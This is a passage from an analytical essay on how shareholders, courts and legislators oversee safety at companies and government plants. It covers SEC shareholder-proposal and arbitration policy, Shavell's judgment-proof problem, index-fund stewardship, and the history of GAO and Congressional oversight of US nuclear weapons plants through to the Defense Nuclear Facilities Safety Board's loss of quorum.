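In a securities class action, investors claim that they lost money because a company misled the market. They must show that a statement was false or misleading and that the people behind it knew this or were reckless about it. They must also show a loss, so they usually wait to sue until the stock price falls. If the price falls because a plant has exploded, the suit comes too late to protect the workers.

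The money also goes to investors, not the injured. The company or its insurer generally pays, so shareholders who still own the stock bear part of the cost of compensating those who bought at the wrong time. The suit can still bring out useful information, because if it survives the company's first attempt to have it dismissed, the investors' lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath.

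Selling stock is much faster and needs nobody's permission. Heavy selling can worry executives, who often receive much of their pay in stock. But executives can't tell from a falling price which safety problem to fix, and the shares go to buyers who may care less about the problem. A fund that tracks a market index has to keep the stock as long as the company stays in the index.

People injured by a company can sue it for damages without owning stock. They can also obtain documents and testimony, and a jury may add punitive damages. These suits begin only after somebody is hurt, but if the product is still on sale, an early suit may come before many others are injured. However, workers' compensation laws stop most employees from suing their own employer, and many settlements keep the documents secret. Victims also cannot normally collect more than the company and its insurers can pay, because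 shareholders have limited liability.

### Votes and shareholder proposals

Shareholders elect directors once a year, or less often at some companies, usually from a list the board has drawn up. Running rival candidates can cost millions of dollars. A shareholder proposal is much cheaper. Under SEC Rule 14a-8, which dates from 1942, someone who has held $2,000 of stock for three years can put one on the company's ballot.

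A shareholder vote on a proposal is usually only advisory. Shareholders have to submit the proposal about four months before the company sends out its ballot, which is too slow for an emergency. The company may also leave out proposals about its ordinary business, which can include how it maintains a particular plant, so shareholders concerned about safety tend to ask for a report or a new policy.

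Even when a shareholder proposal fails, directors learn from the vote what worries the company's owners. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) describes the ballot as a source of information for boards, especially on newer subjects such as artificial intelligence.

The SEC has been withdrawing from this system in steps. Companies that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal used to ask its staff for an informal ruling. On November 17, 2025, the staff stopped answering most of these requests for a year, citing a government shutdown and a backlog of other work, according to McDermott's *SEC steps back from the shareholder proposal game*. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include pension funds, asked the SEC to reverse this decision in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026). Instead,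 the SEC (2026) proposed on September 16, 2026, to repeal the rule altogether.

It argued that the rule exceeds its legal authority and may have discouraged states from writing their own. Atkins has also complained of a "tyranny of the minority". In the 2025–26 season, one person was behind about 41 percent of the proposals that went to a vote, and only 8 percent of that person's proposals won a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. The staff's withdrawal caused less trouble than some had predicted. Shareholders filed six lawsuits over excluded proposals that season, according to Mayer Brown's *Chair Atkins Addresses Materiality and Shareholder Proposal Reform*. Companies may have behaved reasonably, or few shareholders may be willing to pay for a lawsuit over an advisory vote.

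In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026), an investor who often files shareholder proposals, argues for keeping the rule. McRitchie calls proposals a cheap early warning and objects that the SEC counted savings of about $39.6 million a year without putting a dollar value on any benefit. The essay cites research that associates passing a governance proposal with a 1.3 percent rise in the stock price. But that research is about corporate governance and provides little evidence on whether proposals prevent accidents.

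The comment period closed on November 20, and the SEC had not held its final vote by December 1. If it repeals the rule, state law and company bylaws will decide who can put a proposal to a shareholder vote. Texas already lets listed companies require shareholders to own $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the shares before they can submit one. Investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" among states (Law360, *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*).

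### Companies without listed shares

Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out that Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty of oversight applies to private companies too. Most other tools work poorly or not at all at such companies. A company with no listed securities and fewer than 2,000 shareholders on its books can usually avoid filing reports with the SEC, however large or dangerous it is. It also has no public stock price to fall, and its shareholders may need the company's consent to sell.

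Large investors in a private company rely on contracts. Before investing, they can bargain for a seat on the board, regular financial reports, or a veto over decisions such as selling the company. An investor with these rights can phone the chief executive and expect an answer, unlike someone who owns a hundred shares in a listed company. But the contracts are usually secret, and their terms mostly protect the investment.

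Blue Bell gained an investor of this kind after the outbreak, when it was running out of cash. Moo Partners, a fund controlled by the Texas investor Sid Bass, provided a $125 million credit line and paid $100 million for the right to buy 42 percent of the company. In return, the fund could appoint a director with a third of the board's votes.

In February 2016 that director proposed that Kruse stop being both chief executive and chairman. The directors agreed, but they voted again after Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive. This time only Rankin sided with the fund's director. Kruse kept both jobs, even though the fund had rescued the company less than a year after three customers' deaths became public.

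### Texas and mandatory arbitration

Texas has made derivative suits harder to bring. SB 29, a law in force since May 14, 2025, lets listed Texas companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of the stock, for anyone who files such a suit. Southwest Airlines adopted a minimum two days later, while it was considering a demand from a shareholder, Vladimir Gusinsky, according to the National Law Review.

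Gusinsky owned 100 of Southwest's roughly 491 million shares, as Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) reports, and would have needed nearly 15 million to bring a derivative suit. A federal judge dismissed the suit on March 17, 2026. According to Sidley, the court reasoned that Gusinsky had lost very little, because any money recovered would have gone to Southwest.

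That reasoning also supports the law. Someone with 100 shares has almost nothing at stake in whether the suit succeeds or wastes the company's time, while the lawyers may collect a large fee. But the investors who own 3 percent of a large company are mostly founders, who may be the people the suit is about, and big fund managers, who rarely sue. If nobody who can sue is willing to, a duty of oversight has little force.

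The SEC has meanwhile made it easier for companies to keep investors out of court. It had long discouraged companies from going public with a clause that sends investors' claims to a private arbitrator instead of a judge. On September 17, 2025, the SEC voted 3–1 to stop letting such arbitration clauses delay a stock listing (Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025)). It argued that the securities laws do not override the federal law that protects arbitration agreements, according to Fenwick's *SEC Weighs in on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*.

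The rocket maker SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. When it went public in 2026, it became the first major company to use the new policy, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026). Its bylaws send shareholder disputes to a Texas business court. That court cannot hear the most important federal fraud claims, so those go to arbitration, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* explains. Shareholders cannot bring class actions in any forum. SpaceX also adopted the 3 percent ownership requirement for derivative suits, which equaled about $53 billion of stock at the listing price, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*. A group of pension officials thought that probably only Elon Musk, who runs the company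 and controls about 85 percent of its votes, owned that much.

An investor who has lost $2,000 will not hire their own lawyer to prove fraud, so without class actions most small claims will never be filed, though larger investors may still file. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers expect challenges to the bylaws, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. How far other companies can follow SpaceX is unclear, since a 2025 change to Delaware law may restrict mandatory arbitration clauses there, according to Mondaq's *SEC Revisits Mandatory Arbitration Provision in Registration Statements*. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, law professors at New York University, expect arbitration to change how states compete for companies (Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware's Newest Dilemma* (2026)).

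The SEC hopes that less fear of lawsuits will persuade more companies to list. If it does, safety could improve or suffer. A rocket company that lists must publish audited accounts and risk factors, which it could keep confidential while it was private. But arbitration is usually closed to the public, so if the company's executives hide a defect and investors find out, the documents that prove it may never become public.

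## What do owners and legislators each stand to lose from an accident?

Directors or legislators who know about a danger may still rationally choose to do nothing about it, because the people who could prevent an accident usually bear only a small part of the damage.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $300 million a year. Society's expected loss is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year, so the safeguard is worth more than three times its price. But the company's shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than the value of their shares. The accident would cost them $10 billion, which makes their expected loss $100 million a year. If money is all they care about, they will not spend $300 million a year to avoid it.

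### Damage the company could never pay for

A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it did but cannot collect more than the company has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such people engage in too many risky activities and take too little care. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on running it safely.

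In Shavell's model, a company that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. If an accident does L of damage, society is best off when x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected damage, is as low as possible. A company that is indifferent to risk and must pay for every accident it causes, but has assets of only y, less than L, will minimize x + p(x)y instead. It will spend less on care, because preventing an accident saves it only y.

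By this reasoning, the owners in the example would buy the safeguard if their company were worth more than $30 billion, even though the plant would be no more dangerous. A large company therefore has a reason to put its riskiest plant in a small subsidiary, because accident victims would then find it hard to claim the parent's money.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs $80 million a year and halves the risk. If the company has to pay for every accident, the safeguard saves its owners only $50 million a year, so they decline it. Under a negligence rule it could save them the full $100 million, because a company that took proper care would owe nothing, so they would buy it. They would not pay $300 million for a safeguard under either rule.

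Insurance could close the gap, but the owners have little reason to buy it. A fair premium for $100 billion of coverage would be $1 billion a year, and nine-tenths of that would cover damage they would never have to pay for. If the law made them buy it, they would install the safeguard to avoid the premium. This works only if the insurer can check what the company does. An insurer can verify that a utility has installed a valve, but may not be able to tell how well it trains its operators. A fully insured utility might then train them less well than one with its own assets at risk.

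The law can also require a company to hold minimum assets, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may shut out smaller firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Legislatures often compromise. The Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957, for example, requires US nuclear power companies to carry insurance and share the cost of one another's accidents, but it also caps their total liability. Shavell suggests that the threat of prison might deter people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit. In a large company, though, prosecutors face Bovens's problem of many hands.

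Settlements can fall far short of the harm. Chen and Wittry (2026) report in *Production and Externalities* that at least 12 companies have agreed to pay a total of more than $65 billion over opioids, about 4 percent of what the epidemic costs in a single year. Limited liability explains only part of the shortfall, since victims also have to prove who caused their losses, and many settle for less than they lost.

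Owners may not even lose their whole stake. *Private Profits and Public Business*, an article in the Texas Law Review, points out that governments often feel compelled to rescue essential banks, utilities and defense contractors. If a rescue let the owners in the example keep half of their $10 billion, their expected loss would fall to $50 million a year.

### Investors who own the whole market

Many shareholders have money in hundreds of other companies too, often through an index fund, which holds every stock in a market index. Suppose $40 billion of the damage falls on other listed companies, perhaps because the accident closes a port. Investors who own the whole market would lose that $40 billion as well as the $10 billion company. Their expected loss is 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million a year, so they should want the safeguard even though it lowers the profits of the company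 that pays for it. (If the company's $10 billion went to victims in proportion to their losses, the other listed companies would get $4 billion back. The expected loss would then be $460 million, which is still more than the safeguard costs.)

Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, argues that diversified investors should want to reduce the harm that their companies do to one another. Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, argues that an investor can offset one company's bad luck by owning many, but cannot diversify away a shock that hits all of them. He therefore thinks that index funds should worry less about each company's performance and use their votes to reduce dangers to the whole market, such as climate change or a banking crisis. For example, a fund might back a large bank's managers against investors who want the bank to take more risk.

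Index funds have enough votes to influence how companies manage risk. The three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together hold more than 20 percent of the average company in the S&P 500 index, according to *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism*. In 2021 they backed a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, in a campaign that put three new directors on ExxonMobil's board to deal with climate risk.

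But the people who run a fund gain very little from a safer market. Suppose a fund manager holds 8 percent of every listed company on behalf of its clients. The safeguard would save those clients $40 million a year in expected losses and cost them $24 million, for a net gain of $16 million. If the manager charges 0.05 percent of assets, that gain adds $8,000 to its annual fees, not enough to pay one engineer to inspect the plant. Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) argue more generally that fund managers bear the full cost of such work and capture a small fraction of the benefit. Managers may also avoid a fight with a company whose business they want. *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) presents evidence on what index funds do that is broadly consistent with these weak incentives.

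Competition gives index funds little reason to monitor managers, because a rival fund owns the same stocks and gets the same gain without doing the work. Ordinary shareholders free-ride on one another in the same way. According to Chen and Wittry, when monitoring becomes too expensive, owners tend to pay managers for output instead, which encourages managers to skip maintenance. In US coal mines, safety violations rose when ownership became more dispersed.

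Gordon accepts that cheap index funds cannot investigate every company and suggests that they instead vote mostly on other shareholders' proposals. Someone must first file those proposals, which would be harder if the SEC carried out its plan to repeal Rule 14a-8. In a second article titled *Systematic Stewardship*, published a year after the first in reply to critics, Gordon (2023) acknowledged that current institutions and politics limit what fund managers can do. Rose (2024) doubts in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship* that such efforts would leave investors better off once the practical obstacles are counted.

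Funds also have little influence over a company that somebody else controls. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, looked at 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a global stock index. Among those outside the United States, Canada and Britain, 94 percent had insiders who held more than 20 percent of the shares. Pressure on a listed company may also only move the danger elsewhere. *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* describes how big oil companies sold some of their dirtiest operations to private firms, which kept running them.

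The most serious objection for public safety is that much of the harm falls outside listed companies. In the example, the other $60 billion of damage falls on residents, small businesses and governments, so investors do not count it. If the accident did less than $20 billion of damage to other listed companies, investors who owned the whole market would decline the safeguard too. An explosion that killed thousands of people but disrupted little business could easily do less damage to those companies than that. Some index fund investors might live next to the plant and want it made safe, but a fund manager who looks only at returns would not take that into account.

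Even harm that reaches other companies may count for little to shareholders if it comes late. Tallarita notes that experts usually discount future climate damage by 1 to 3 percent a year, while the stock market's rate is 7 percent or more. At 2 percent, $100 of damage 20 years from now counts as $67 today, but at 7 percent it counts as $26.

### The same danger in a congressional district

If a federal agency owned the plant, the Treasury could pay for $100 billion of damage, so a government that counted every cost would buy the safeguard. But taxpayers would bear that cost, and legislators could lose at most their seats in an election. They would lose no more if the accident killed ten thousand people than if it killed ten, so in a sense they have limited liability too.

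The chance of the accident happening during a House member's two-year term is about 2 percent, and during a senator's six-year term it is about 6 percent. Voters could also blame the president, the agency, the contractor and the rest of Congress. If an accident gave the local House member a one-in-four chance of losing the next election, the danger would add only half a percentage point to the member's risk of defeat in any one term.

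The plant's contracts bring jobs to the district now. Federal agencies spent $714 billion in fiscal year 2023 on unclassified contracts performed in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Districts With $136 Billion in Contracts to Get First-Term Reps* (2024). That averages about $1.6 billion per House district. *The Impact of Federal Spending on House Election Outcomes*, a study from the 1990s, estimated that an extra $100 of federal spending per resident, not counting transfers such as pensions, was worth as much as 2 percent of the vote to the incumbent. In a district of 760,000 people, $100 per resident comes to $76 million. A member who gets the plant shut for repairs could lose that advantage at the next election.

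Safety work can also bring jobs, so a legislator may be glad to have a $300 million safeguard built in their district. Conflict arises when safety requires stopping production or taking money from a project in another member's district. Small contracts, such as those for inspections, also earn legislators less credit. Kasdin and Lin argue in *Contracts, Agency Vulnerability, and the Allocation of Federal Funds* that legislators can claim credit only for contracts large enough for voters to notice. They found that agencies directed larger contracts to Democratic districts after Democrats won control of Congress in 2006.

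The Sentinel missile shows how strong local support for a program can be. The Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of US military spending, reports that the program's leading champions are senators from Montana, North Dakota, Utah and Wyoming, states that have major missile bases or do major work on Sentinel. These senators cite jobs as well as nuclear deterrence, and have stood by the program although its cost has risen 81 percent since 2020. In August 2025 one of them, John Hoeven of North Dakota, held a meeting to help speed up the missile's deployment (Office of Senator John Hoeven, *Hoeven Organizes Meeting with ICBM Director, Task Force 21* (2025)). Their support is evidence that legislators will tolerate high costs, but it doesn't show that they will tolerate danger. Congress did, however, press NASA to fly the Space Shuttle more often.

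*The American Warfare State* acknowledges that most quantitative studies find no systematic link between defense spending in a district and its member of Congress's support for the military budget. But the book does find a link where the local economy depends on the defense industry. That would include a remote town where a weapons plant employs much of the population.

### Do voters punish disasters?

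Legislators might be more careful if they expected voters to hold them responsible. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) cites research by Achen and Bartels, who found that voters punish incumbents for droughts and floods. That threat ought to have some effect when the danger is an industrial accident, which care can prevent. But even if the local member were certain to lose the next election after an accident, the danger would add only 2 percentage points to the risk of defeat in any one term.

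Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in more than 3,000 counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but on average did not respond to spending on preparation, although each dollar of it saved about $15 in later damage. They suggest this is because relief is often paid to individuals, while a flood barrier protects everyone a little and its benefit may come after the president has left office. They add that voters cannot see how bad a flood would have been without the barrier.

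*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In two national surveys, one of 2,932 adults, large majorities supported spending more on it, even if that meant higher taxes or less money for other programs. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Since survey answers have no consequences for respondents, the paper also examines real ballot measures on disaster prevention, which passed as often as other measures.

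The two findings can both be true. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may want prevention but seldom hear when a politician has funded it. Legislators may also misread voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about prevention. If the problem is a lack of information, publicity could fix some of it for levees and fire crews, but this would be harder for a secret weapons plant, where voters may not know the danger exists.

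A minority party has a stronger reason to look for danger, because it can gain from exposing a fault before anyone is hurt, while the president's party runs the agency and will take most of the blame. Members from outside the plant's district have no local jobs to protect, but a minority member whose district depends on the plant has as much reason to keep quiet as anyone in the majority. Although the majority controls hearings and subpoenas, the minority can use the findings of a GAO audit in its next campaign. But, as with the challengers Cameron and Gordon describe, voters will listen only to an alarm they can easily check. They can look at a photograph of a leaking tank, but they can't easily check a claim that a plant has a 1 percent chance of disaster each year.

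## Did Congress catch the dangers in the US nuclear weapons plants?

GAO described serious faults in the weapons plants in 1981, but Congress did not create an outside safety board until 1988. By then decades of waste had soaked into the ground, and by early 1990 the plants had almost stopped working.

### A committee that wanted the program to grow

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the nuclear weapons program for both houses of Congress from 1946 to 1977. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the plants, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". This access made it better placed than most committees to find hidden dangers.

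But the committee also promoted the program. Its leaders pressed for more plutonium and for the hydrogen bomb, and later championed nuclear submarines and nuclear power. Members who had argued for the plants for years had little reason to publicize their faults, and secrecy kept most other people from checking. The committee did sometimes bring out bad news, as in 1957 and 1959, when its hearings on radioactive fallout made a great deal of data public. But voters were already asking about fallout because it was turning up in milk across the country, while few knew enough to ask about leaking drums inside the guarded plants.

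In 1974 Congress decided that one agency should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. It gave regulation of private reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and gave the weapons plants to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977. The department regulated its own plants, and neither the new commission nor the federal workplace safety agency had authority over them. The conflict of interest that Congress had removed from private reactors therefore remained at the weapons plants. In 1977 Congress also abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among several other committees.

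### What GAO found in 1981

Patricia Schroeder, who represented Denver in the House, asked GAO whether someone other than the Department of Energy should oversee safety at the plants. Rocky Flats, which machined plutonium for warheads, was about 16 miles from Denver, and far more of her voters lived near it than worked there.

GAO's *Better Oversight Needed for Safety and Health Activities at DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (August 1981) reported that production often took priority over safety. The private contractors who ran the plants were responsible for both. The Department of Energy's safety office in Washington could advise the plants but had no authority over them.

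In one case the auditors described, a Rocky Flats worker noticed on June 9, 1980, a badly fitted filter on a glove box, a sealed case with built-in gloves for handling radioactive material. The worker told a supervisor. Three days later staff checked the area, found contamination and shut the box down. The worker then complained to the department that the supervisor had left the hazard in place to avoid interrupting production. The department's local office did not investigate the complaint. It replied 23 days later that it could not substantiate the claim and that safety was the contractor's responsibility.

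At Hanford, a plutonium site in Washington state, department inspectors found in November 1978 that several alarms in a waste storage plant were not working. The alarms were supposed to warn of radioactive water before it could flood nearby work areas. The inspectors told the contractor, but found alarms still out of order in January and April 1979. In November 1979, contaminated water leaked out undetected. The contractor fixed the problem in February 1980.

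Some dangers had gone uncorrected for lack of money. A 1975 study of a plutonium building at the Mound plant in Ohio had concluded that a direct hit by a tornado could kill people and do more than $25 million of damage. Safety staff had asked for a repair every year since 1977, and its cost had risen from $1.5 million to about $2 million. The department could partly defend the delay because a direct hit was unlikely. Counting only property damage, a $2 million repair would be worth its cost only if the chance of a hit over the building's remaining life was above 8 percent. But that calculation leaves out the deaths, and the department's own safety division rated the repair an extremely high priority.

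The department was also short of people who could check the contractors' work. Its Savannah River office in South Carolina had a backlog of about 19 safety studies and calculated that it would need 28 years to review them. It shortened that time by assigning more staff and making the reviews less thorough. In Washington, the staff who reviewed reactor safety had shrunk from 17 in 1976 to four, and only two of them had much experience with reactors.

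GAO recommended moving the safety office higher up in the department and giving it control of safety staff at the plants. It also suggested that Congress order the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review a sample of plants and report within a year. It did not recommend permanent outside regulation, partly because of secrecy. GAO wrote that another drawback of outside regulators was, "strangely enough, their total independence and objectivity", because they would be poor judges of how a shutdown might affect national security. The department made a similar argument for regulating itself.

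The auditors also overlooked a large problem, chemical waste, such as the solvents workers used to clean metal parts. They checked how the plants monitored radioactive releases and even cited Rocky Flats as a good example, because Colorado's health department took more than 175 samples a month around the plant and compared its results with the contractor's.

### Why it took seven years

The department replied in October 1981 that it disagreed and had a good safety record. According to GAO (1982), the department argued that GAO had misunderstood its approach to safety, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lacked expertise in reactors that make bomb material, and that a review would cost too much and could interfere with national security.

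The point about expertise was reasonable, since the commission mostly dealt with power reactors, but the department was short of experts itself. The department's safety record was harder to dispute, and GAO had conceded that injuries and recorded radiation doses were low. However, those figures are a poor guide to the risk of rare accidents, and they don't measure groundwater contamination.

Schroeder asked the auditors for a follow-up review. GAO's *DOE's Safety and Health Oversight Program at Nuclear Facilities Could Be Strengthened* (1983) reported that department officials said they had taken "no direct actions" on the 1981 report, although they had acted on a similar study of their own. The department was nonetheless answering complaints better and reviewing old buildings faster. But the safety office still lacked authority, and the official in charge of it was also responsible for the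 nation's oil reserves.

In September 1985 the department appointed an assistant secretary for environment, safety and health, four years after GAO first recommended raising the office's rank. In 1986 GAO again called for outsiders to review the safety studies, and the department replied that the new office was independent enough.

The delay probably had several causes. GAO had at first asked mainly for an internal reorganization, which the department could adopt in pieces. The Reagan administration was building up the nuclear arsenal, so closing a plant for repairs meant delaying warheads. The Armed Services committees, which authorized the plants' budgets, were also responsible for getting the weapons built. The committees that asked for the harshest audits had much less say over the money.

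Two events in 1986 helped break the deadlock. In April a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and GAO soon compared it with a reactor at Hanford. In November Democrats won the Senate, and John Glenn of Ohio became chair of its Governmental Affairs Committee. Ohio had several weapons plants, including one at Fernald that had released uranium dust over its neighbors. Glenn introduced a bill to create an independent safety board.

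At a Senate hearing in March 1987, GAO disclosed that the Savannah River reactors might not be able to cool their cores in a serious accident. The contractor had reduced the reactors' power the previous fall, and the department cut it again after the hearing because the National Academy of Sciences thought the first reduction too small. This is the best evidence of a danger caught in time, but Congress can claim only part of the credit.

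In his 1988 testimony, *Environmental, Safety, and Health Oversight of the Department of Energy's Operations*, Keith Fultz of GAO listed more than 25 reports and statements on the subject. GAO now wanted a permanent outside overseer that was independent, had technical experts, could review plants when it needed to, published its findings, and had clear authority to make the department address them. The department had set up its own advisory committee, but Fultz said it failed at least two of these five tests. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) repeated the case that July, and in September Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB).

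The board could inspect the plants, station its own people there and publish recommendations, which the energy secretary had to publicly accept or reject. It could not order repairs or fine anyone. In the week the president signed the law, two committees disclosed a list of 30 serious reactor incidents at Savannah River, some of them three decades old. Nobody had shown Congress the list during seven years of audits and hearings, although a scientist working for the contractor, DuPont, had compiled it in 1985.

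### The plant left off the list

The new board had no authority over Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. GAO's *Attention to Health and Safety Needed at Pantex* (1991) found that the plant had the same kinds of problems GAO had found elsewhere in the 1980s, and one of the highest injury rates in the weapons complex.

Secrecy is the most likely reason for the omission. Pantex handled finished weapons, whose designs are among the government's most closely guarded secrets, while plants like Hanford handled nuclear material. In 1981, GAO had itself cited access to classified plants as an argument against outside regulation. Congress extended the board's authority to weapons assembly in late 1991, and *Pantex Trip Report* (DeLoach, 1992) describes a visit by the board's staff in July 1992.

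### The raid on Rocky Flats

On June 6, 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats. They were looking for evidence that the contractor, Rockwell International, had illegally stored and dumped hazardous waste. The FBI's application for a search warrant quoted a 1986 department memo that called some of the plant's waste facilities "patently illegal".

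Congress had created the safety board nine months earlier, but the board did not begin work until that October, according to GAO. The titles on Fultz's list of audits mention Hanford, Savannah River and the Ohio plants, but not Rocky Flats. GAO did publish a summary of the plant's main problems, including contaminated groundwater, in October 1988, more than two years after the memo and eight months before the raid.

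Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. Prosecutors could not prove the most dramatic allegation, that workers had secretly burned waste at night. Plutonium production at Rocky Flats stopped in late 1989 and never resumed. The cleanup took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

The other plants were in little better shape. In March 1990, Victor Rezendes of GAO told a House panel that the complex was "virtually shut-down" and that fixing it could cost up to $155 billion (*DOE's Management and Oversight of the Nuclear Weapons Complex*). According to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1994), Energy Department officials later acknowledged that safety had come second to production, as GAO had reported in 1981.

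### Why the contractors' shareholders kept quiet

Rockwell and DuPont were large listed companies, and their directors could have demanded every safety report from the plants, but their shareholders had almost no financial reason to want this. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government promised to pay claims from the public if a contractor caused a nuclear accident, even through gross negligence. Limited liability already capped shareholders' losses at what they had invested, and the indemnity protected most of that investment.

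It also covered ordinary pollution from the plants if the material was radioactive. In 2016 Rockwell's successor and Dow Chemical, which had run Rocky Flats before Rockwell, agreed to pay $375 million to neighbors whose property had lost value. The companies expected the Energy Department to reimburse them.

The department also repaid the contractors' operating costs and, until reforms that began in 1990, many of their fines. Rezendes testified that it had paid some contractors substantial bonuses despite serious safety problems at their plants. DuPont ran Savannah River for nearly 40 years for its costs and a fee of one dollar, so an investor had no reason to think about the site. Rockwell paid its $18.5 million criminal fine itself, but the fine equaled roughly half a day of the company's sales, which were about $12 billion a year.

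One argument for indemnity was that, without it, a careful company might have refused to run a plutonium plant, leaving the work to a firm with less to lose. But if the government takes over the owners' risk, it also has to watch the managers, and the department was doing that badly. After the raid, the energy secretary, James Watkins, required safety and the environment to count for at least 51 percent of a contractor's performance score, and proposed making contractors pay more of their own fines. Congress had already amended Price-Anderson in 1988 to let the department fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, though it exempted several nonprofit contractors.

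### Engineers who worried about the bombs

Bomb designers warned about the weapons much earlier than anyone in Congress. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium both times. Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory in New Mexico, studied how fire affects a bomb's wiring. They found that melting insulation and charred circuit boards could send electricity to the wrong places, possibly including the detonators.

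By the early 1970s, designers had enclosed the firing circuits in a barrier with a switch called a strong link, which opens the path only for a unique pattern of signals. Inside the barrier they put a weak link, a part that fails at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak link fails before the strong link does, which disables the bomb. Other designers developed an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident.

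In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that some bombs on alert aircraft did not meet modern safety standards. He recommended modifying them or flying them only when essential. New safety devices entered service in 1977, but the Air Force preferred to spend money on new weapons rather than alter old ones. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons burned for about three hours at a base in North Dakota, but the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

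Congress began to address the problem seriously in the spring of 1990, when the heads of the weapons laboratories told it of their concerns and The Washington Post reported those concerns. They worried most about the SRAM-A, a missile carried by bombers that stood fueled and ready to take off. In June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missile removed from those bombers. The House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the whole arsenal.

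The Drell panel reported in December 1990 that only about half the weapons had the modern electrical safeguards and about a quarter had the safer explosive. It recommended fitting the safeguards throughout the arsenal. It also questioned the safety of the W88, a new submarine warhead that used the older explosive and sat close to the missile's rocket fuel.

President George H. W. Bush took all bombers off alert in September 1991 and withdrew the Army's nuclear artillery shells. The end of the Cold War made both steps easier, so the panel deserves only some of the credit. The Navy kept the W88 warhead, and the government put in fresh explosive of the older type when it renovated the warhead three decades later.

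Cheney took the SRAM-A missile off alert within weeks once the warning about it reached Congress and the press. That took only an order and required little of anyone, whereas fixing Rocky Flats meant stopping warhead production. The long delay came before the warning reached Congress, because the people who knew about the fault could not discuss it in public and the officials they told did not want to pay for a repair.

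### A safety board with one member

The safety board is supposed to have five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It has lacked a quorum since January 31, 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025), and since October 2025 its only remaining member has been Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027. Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations, its main power, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on the antinuclear site nuclear-news. The post blames both the Biden and Trump administrations for leaving seats empty.

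The board's staff still inspect the plants, but the department is showing them less. Lee (2026) wrote to the energy secretary in April to ask for a plan to restore access or a formal refusal. On July 10, DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the secretary had not replied and that the board's access problems were the worst in its history. The department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. The staff had been unable to review the electrical testers that protect warheads at Pantex from stray current, a hazard similar to the one that had worried Sandia's engineers.

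Among other reasons for their refusals, officials said that some documents were internal drafts and others covered buildings outside the board's authority. A department is entitled to some private discussion, but the board had been receiving several of these reports and attending some of these meetings for years. The department had restricted the board's access before, in a 2018 order that GAO found inconsistent with the law, according to HSToday. The department replaced the order in 2020, and Congress made the two agencies write an access agreement, which they signed in 2022.

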